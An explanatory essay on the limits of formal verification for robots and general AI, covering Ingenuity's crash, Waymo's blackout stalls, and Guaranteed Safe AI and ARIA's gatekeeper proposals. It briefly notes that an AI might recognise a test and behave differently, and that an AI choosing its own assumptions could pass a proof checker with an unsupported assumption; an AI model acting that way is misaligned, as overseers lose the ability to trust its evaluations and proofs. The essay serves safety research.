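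The warehouse camera was an easy case. Everyone agrees on what a shelf is, so the assumption that the camera reports the shelf in at least one of the first three frames is precise. In a forest, the camera has to report obstacles. The robot can drive through a fern, but not if there is a tree stump behind it. Whether a fern is an obstacle therefore depends on what is behind the leaves, how fast the robot is moving and the size of its wheels.

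On a street, a system may detect a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and conclude that a pedestrian is crossing the road. People carrying umbrellas may be rare in the training data. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also points out that some errors are more serious than others. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph speed limit. If one detector misreads 1% of give-way signs as stop signs and another misreads 1% as 30 mph speed limits, they have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor specification.

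Researchers can specify narrower properties. A common one for image-recognition networks is that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount, such as 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Software can prove this for a given picture. But if a person in a black coat moves by one pixel in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by nearly 255, so the proof for the first picture doesn't cover the picture taken after the person moves.

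Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the camera. The requirement "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state precisely and doesn't mention any learned component. This is an improvement because it avoids defining a correct answer for every picture, but verification still requires evidence about the camera. In their example, the vehicle checks the distance with its own sensors, so if none of them detects a glass door, the vehicle can pass the check while driving into the door.

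### What the surveys show

The 2019 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* named interaction with unstructured environments as one of the most prominent challenges in the field. It examined 156 papers and analysed 63 of them, published between 2007 and 2018. It found that modelling physical surroundings had received limited attention, which it attributed to the difficulty of the task.

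Some research verified a robot's decisions but ignored its surroundings. Other projects assumed the surroundings were fixed and known beforehand. A third approach used a separate component to turn sensor data into statements such as "obstacle ahead", but often still implicitly assumed a fixed, known world. Probabilistic models went further but still left out situations nobody had foreseen. The survey excluded detailed models of human behaviour as beyond the formal methods of the time.

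Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, extended the period to 2024 and searched more widely. They narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 runtime verification and 18 theorem proving, with some papers counted more than once. To model systems, 117 papers used states and transitions and 12 used differential equations. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a robot with a component such as a neural network.

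These figures show which methods researchers use, but not how well the methods work outdoors, because Azaiez and colleagues did not sort the papers by type of environment. Model checking covers only the states in the model, so its popularity does not reduce the problem of unlisted conditions. The number of papers on runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that more challenging environments are part of the reason, which is plausible but is an interpretation. They also warn that their search terms named all three methods, which may have inflated the counts.

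*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports the clearest successes in constrained places such as closed factories and warehouses, and describes the field as far from supporting equally strong claims about open and changing ones. Even systems that developers call "real-world" usually work under restrictions. For example, a maintenance robot at a solar farm operates behind a fence, and a hospital triage system uses information from real clinicians but has not yet been evaluated with real patients.

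This finding is based on a five-day workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants discussed 11 case studies. Most of the participants work on formal methods or autonomous agents and have little reason to understate what their field can do, which makes their modest verdict more credible, but it is still expert opinion. Measuring the difference would require applying the same methods to similar robots in closed and open environments and comparing the results, which none of the three surveys did.

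### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the small helicopter Ingenuity to make up to five test flights on Mars within 30 days. The helicopter flew 72 times over almost three years. JPL and the aircraft company AeroVironment then investigated the accident that ended the mission, and JPL published the main findings in December 2024.

Ingenuity estimated its speed over the ground by tracking visible features, such as pebbles, from one camera image to the next. JPL designed this method for flat ground with plenty of texture. By January 2024, the helicopter had reached an area of steep sand ripples with almost no features and had already made an emergency landing on its 71st flight. On the 72nd, a short vertical hop, it climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to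 track. Contact was lost 32 seconds into the flight.

The investigators think the most likely scenario is that the helicopter touched down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tilted abruptly, which broke its rotor blades. They could not examine the wreck, and other explanations also fit the data.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a speed estimate can drift without images. An aircraft can still add up its measured accelerations, but if its estimate of its own tilt is wrong by one degree, it mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration, or the reverse. On Mars this part is 3.7 × sin 1°, or about 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds the estimated speed is wrong by nearly 0.8 m/s. (The one degree is an illustration, not a figure from the investigation.)

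The designers knew that the camera needed textured terrain and had listed this as a condition, but it no longer held when the mission continued far beyond the terrain they had planned for. The flight record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because under the zero-failure rule, 71 flights without losing the helicopter support only an upper limit of about 4% on the probability of loss per flight, at 95% confidence, and only for terrain like that of the earlier flights.

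### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, or 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car would also request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

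A queue can fail this way suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, waits stay short. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after 12 minutes a new request has 120 others ahead of it and waits three minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many assistants it has for its fleet. Testing one car at one dark junction, even 299 times, would not have exposed the problem, because each car's waiting time depended on how many others were sending requests at the same moment.

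Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

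According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews were blocked on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disabled mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Whether or not the networks contributed, the power cut had put out the traffic signals, raised the demand for remote help and threatened the connection to it. An engineer who treated these three effects as independent would have considered the combination extremely unlikely.

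Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and they worked in smaller power cuts. Now that large power cuts are on the list of known conditions, the company has added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer.

The helicopter and robotaxi cases show how a condition comes to be missing, although neither is an example of a failed formal proof. In both cases, the developers knew about the physical hazard and had planned for a limited form of it, but operations then grew beyond that limit. Someone could have foreseen both problems by reviewing the assumptions each time the terrain or the fleet changed. The two cases are therefore better evidence for the value of regular reviews than for the claim that open environments are full of things nobody could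 imagine.

### What engineers can still prove

Formal verification can still be useful outdoors, partly because an assumption can limit an effect without naming its causes. A proof that assumes only that the robot can brake at 1 m/s² or more holds on wet leaves, spilled paint and substances nobody has thought of, as long as the robot can still brake that hard. Far fewer effects matter to a stopping robot than there are things that might be lying on the ground. However, the assumption does not cover conditions that act in some other way, such as a hole that the camera does not detect.

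Developers can also confine the proof to a small part of the system. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller operates the system most of the time and a simpler, verified controller serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup when it detects that the unverified controller is about to violate a safety requirement. This allows the unverified controller to be as complex as developers want, but the decision module still depends on correct sensor data.

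*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests giving every component its own assumptions and guarantees and verifying each component with whichever method suits it. When an assumption fails, the engineer can trace which guarantees depend on it. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that a runtime monitor can check efficiently, even if they are stronger than the proof needs. At the time of writing, they had extracted such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

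| Claim | Does it survive in an open setting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The control software matches its design and never deadlocks | Yes | It concerns the program, although the hardware must work as assumed |
| The decision logic chooses a safe action when its inputs are correct | Yes | The proof covers every combination of inputs in the model |
| The robot stops from 2 m/s within 2.4 m if it brakes at 1 m/s² or more and reacts within 0.2 s | Yes, as a conditional claim | Measurements or a monitor must support both bounds |
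| The camera detects every person | No | Nobody has an agreed specification that covers all scenes |
| The robot will never injure anyone in this forest | No | It would need a complete list of conditions, including how people will react |

A claim that can still be verified in an unstructured environment can still be too weak to prevent an accident. A proof that Ingenuity's controller lands the helicopter gently when its speed estimate is accurate would have remained valid on the last flight, when the estimate was probably wrong. A proof that a robotaxi never enters a dark junction without any confirmation it has requested would also have held while the cars stood in the way of an ambulance. The robotaxi requirement was incomplete because it treated waiting as harmless.

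Leahy and colleagues insist that society must be able to verify autonomous systems before they enter daily life, whereas Sifakis accepts that even critical systems cannot be free of flaws at design time if their surroundings are unpredictable. He would apply formal verification to small systems where it is affordable and rely on adaptation during operation for much of the rest. For open settings, Sifakis's position fits the current evidence better, because some of the necessary facts do not exist until the system is in use. But adaptation needs limits verified beforehand, such as the lowest braking rate at which the robot may still move and the maximum number of cars that may wait for help at once.

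## Proposals to verify general AI systems against a model of the world

A warehouse robot does one job in one building, but some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems that can take on almost any task, such as chatbots and programs that write software or design molecules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call proposals of this kind Guaranteed Safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems, because testers can overlook a failure and a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

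### An environment model with a much wider scope

The framework has three parts. The world model is a formal description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Ideally this evidence is a proof that anyone can check, or failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation. This three-part structure is close to the 2016 description of verification in terms of a system, an environment and a requirement, and Sanjit Seshia co-authored both papers.

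This approach does not require anyone to understand how the AI works internally. The AI can submit each plan with a proof, and a small trusted program, often called a gatekeeper, blocks any plan whose proof is invalid. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check one.

The world model plays the same role as a robot's environment model but has to cover far more, because by definition it should include every potential future effect that matters to the specification. For the warehouse robot, those effects end at the stopping distance. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice affects the world through what its readers do next. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, the answer depends on the doses, the person's kidney function and what else they take. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification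 ruling out harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

"Harm" is also hard to specify, because people disagree about borderline cases. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) claims, on the basis of information theory, that any specification of such an external, ambiguous concept must be incomplete. The published version is a three-page summary, so the claim needs a fuller argument before it can be relied on heavily. Young instead proposes that hardware enforce safety limits regardless of the software's state, which also reduces the number of facts a guarantee depends on.

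Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
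| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps machine-written, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The levels describe how people build and check a model, not how much anyone has observed. Even at level 4, the laws of physics do not determine how slippery a particular floor is. Level 5 requires no facts about the surroundings, but few useful claims hold in every possible world. The claim about the braking robot fails at this level because some possible worlds have frictionless floors. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

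Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by defining a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier must then check the specification against every behaviour in the set. A large set requires less data, just as a low value of b does for the robot. But if the set includes everything a reader might do with a text, almost no useful text passes, since someone could misuse even a train timetable. A smaller set requires evidence that people stay within it.

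### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for carrying doubt about the world model into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose an AI makes one decision a second for a million seconds, or about 12 days. If ε is one in a million, the rule guarantees only a 37% chance that the property holds throughout. To guarantee a 99% chance, ε has to be about one in 100 million. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that ε is that small takes about 300 million independent steps in which the model is correct, or nine and a half years at one step a second. The steps also have to resemble those the AI will face later, and someone has to notice when the model is wrong.

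One of their suggestions is to deploy the AI for a short period and verify it again before the next. For a 99% guaranteed chance of getting through a single hour, ε can be as high as 2.8 in a million, and 12 days of observation are enough. But without new information between hours, the guaranteed chance of getting through all 278 hours is only about 6%. A shorter period therefore helps mainly if new observations are added to the model each time.

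### Dickson's objection about initial conditions

A model also needs initial conditions, which describe the state it starts from. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss these in a footnote, using the example of whether a molecule is poisonous. The answer depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physics alone, so they propose to infer it from data and treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that obtaining such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

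His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus made from its output would be harmless would require simulating the virus in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

Dickson then considers the data such a simulation would need. In 2024, after several years of work, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors by hand. At the same rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Those drives would describe only one person's brain, but a claim that a virus is harmless has to hold for everyone.

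It is unclear what to measure to verify that a chatbot will not mislead anyone. A reply may end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller does not know whose minds to include in the model of the world.

These examples are convincing about exact prediction, but a guarantee doesn't always need exact prediction. The stopping rule covers every floor where the robot can brake at 4 m/s² or more, so it doesn't require a map of the concrete's surface. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where nobody has found a simple bound to replace the details, as with the effects of an unfamiliar virus or a persuasive text.

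Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving an AI safe relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing the feared outcomes and asking directly why each would or would not happen.

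Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, which makes them easier to challenge but does not reduce the cost of checking them.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to know only one route that works, and can try several, while a verifier has to know that every route is closed. An attacker could therefore succeed without a model complete enough for verification.

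### Do the proposals ask a narrower question?

David Manheim replied that Dickson had attacked a claim nobody needed to make. Simulating whole human bodies might show that a DNA sequence is safe, but the proposals concern the narrower question of what a machine can produce. Manheim cited simpler devices from Dalrymple and colleagues' list, including DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

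Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, gave a similar answer. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are acceptable and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would refuse all others. The proof would then concern the machine's locks, not human biology. If someone opened the case, sensors would detect it and erase the secret keys.

| Claim | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|
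| The machine makes only sequences the board has signed | The machine's design, who holds the signing keys, and which kinds of tampering the sensors detect |
| The machine makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | The same, plus the list and a rule for how close a match has to be |
| The machine makes nothing that could harm a person | The biological effects of every possible sequence, including those nobody has ever made, and what customers do with the products |
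| A chatbot never misleads anyone | What its readers already believe, how they will interpret each reply and whom they will tell |

Proving the first claim requires few facts, mostly about an object that people designed. The board must still answer the biological question, but it does so one sequence at a time and can refuse any sequence it does not understand. This is the same trade as keeping the warehouse robot off wet concrete. Researchers must wait for approval, and the proof offers no protection if the board approves something dangerous.

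However, Manheim is only partly right about what the framework proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Its world model would be the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which is the broad question Dickson had in mind. They also give the examples of a medical diagnosis system with a model of the human body and an AI that proposes ways of stabilising the climate. The last would need facts about interventions that nobody has tried.

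Even the narrow claim requires some inspection. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the design in the proof and has no hidden access or manufacturing defects. This doesn't refute the proposal, but it adds an inspection cost for every machine, and perhaps for every year of use, whereas the design needs to be proved only once.

Omohundro also objects that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. If m is its mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the displacement and v the speed, its energy is

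E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy E changes at a rate of v(ma + kx), where a is the acceleration. The law of motion for the spring is ma = −kx, so that rate is zero and E stays constant. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If k is 50 newtons per metre and someone pulls the weight out by 10 cm and lets go, E is 0.25 joules and the limit is 10 cm.

This replaces an endless simulation with one line of algebra, but someone still has to measure k and know how the motion began. If the weight has a mass of 1 kg and was moving at 1 m/s when released, E is 0.75 joules and the limit is about 17 cm. A good proof method can thus reduce the necessary measurements to two or three numbers, but nobody has found an equally simple conserved quantity for people reading a chatbot's replies.

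### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple designed the programme, and its goal in the original thesis, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

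The plan included a phase in which a dedicated team would develop specialised AI to write the models and proofs. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA abandoned this phase shortly before applications closed. General AI systems had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's funding. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit beyond its focus on controlling physical systems to include software, hardware and other areas.

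His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that they once sent over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. He gave two reasons for the new direction. The first was that AI might change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme had to have an effect sooner. The second was that feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted a toolkit to help people oversee AI systems that carry out longer research tasks on their own.

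Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million originally meant for the specialised AI has gone to tooling, which she attributes to the pace of AI progress. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The first applications are planned for cybersecurity, where Ammann sees urgent need and unusual potential. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, showed that formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even when installed on a helicopter. Larger systems took disproportionately more effort to prove correct, but Ammann expects AI to change that. Applications in energy, transport and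 medical devices would follow as the tools mature.

Neither document gives the cost of obtaining facts about the world as a reason for the change, so the change is not an admission that Dickson was right. But ARIA has chosen to start in a field where that cost is unusually low.

### Why facts about software are cheaper to obtain

An engineer can give the verification tool the full text of a program. Every copy of a program is identical, so a proof about one applies to all, whereas each warehouse robot has its own tyres, which wear. As with device drivers, people designed much of the program's immediate environment, such as the processor's instructions and the format of network messages.

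Programs are also quicker to test. The robot's three million approaches to a shelf would take nearly a year, whereas three million runs of a program at a tenth of a second each take three and a half days, or 50 minutes on 100 computers. Engineers can repeat any program failure exactly.

The largest reduction in the information engineers need comes from not having to predict what an attacker will do. An engineer can let the modelled attacker send any message and prove that the firewall still admits only messages with valid credentials. The proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided they arrive as messages. This approach works because a firewall can always reject a message. It is little use for a car in rush-hour traffic, which has no safe response to everything other drivers could do.

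The proof still leaves out some physical facts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row can change data in the next row. The proof also does not cover an old modem that gives another way into the network, and somebody may have to walk round the power station to find it.

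Broad claims take a lot of information to verify in software too. Another participant in the debate with Dickson asked how one could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would require a model of that server and of every other machine the program might reach. Software therefore makes it easy to obtain the information needed to show that one system resists attack, but not to show that a program harms nothing else.

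The later stages of ARIA's programme will incur more of the data-collection costs that arise in verifying robots. A proof about balancing an electricity grid requires data on demand, weather and equipment failure rates. Grid operators already record much of this, which should reduce the cost. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Checking that a model does not contradict itself requires no new measurements, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

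### What AI assistance changes

AI can reduce the work of verification by writing models, turning informal requirements into formulas, searching for proofs and suggesting cases that a specification has missed. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists without help. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The task suited the AI because the existing program already defined how the new one had to behave.

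Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and data, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on those without getting close to what the proposals need. He may have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to write models, but writing a model does not provide the measurements it needs.

Suppose a verification project costs £250,000, of which £200,000 pays experts to write the model and find the proof and £50,000 pays for measurements. If AI cuts the first sum by 90%, the project costs £70,000, and measurements account for 71% of it instead of 20%. Even free proofs would leave a bill of £50,000. (The sums are invented, but the pattern holds whenever AI reduces one cost more than the other.)

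AI could also make the measurements cheaper. It can extract facts from old records, identify the quantity that most affects the verification result, and look for a weaker assumption that would still support the proof. The warehouse robot could carry out its 299 test stops overnight without staff. But if AI makes modelling easier, engineers may be tempted to add variables, and they would have to obtain a value for each one.

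Learning the world model from data does not avoid this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and they favour Bayesian methods, which consider several theories and weight them by the evidence. Suppose that under one theory a new cleaning product leaves the floor's grip unchanged, and under another it halves the grip. If nobody has braked on the floor since the product came into use, both theories fit the records equally well, so the records do not change their relative weights. More computing power gives a more accurate answer about what the existing data support, but it cannot decide between these two theories, whereas one hard stop on the cleaned floor probably could.

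As proofs become easier to produce, human reviewers will have to concentrate on the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them. An AI that chooses its own assumptions can make the proof easy by assuming, for example, that the robot always brakes at 4 m/s², and the proof will still pass the checker. An independent reviewer therefore has to decide which assumptions the AI may use and ask for the measurements that support them.
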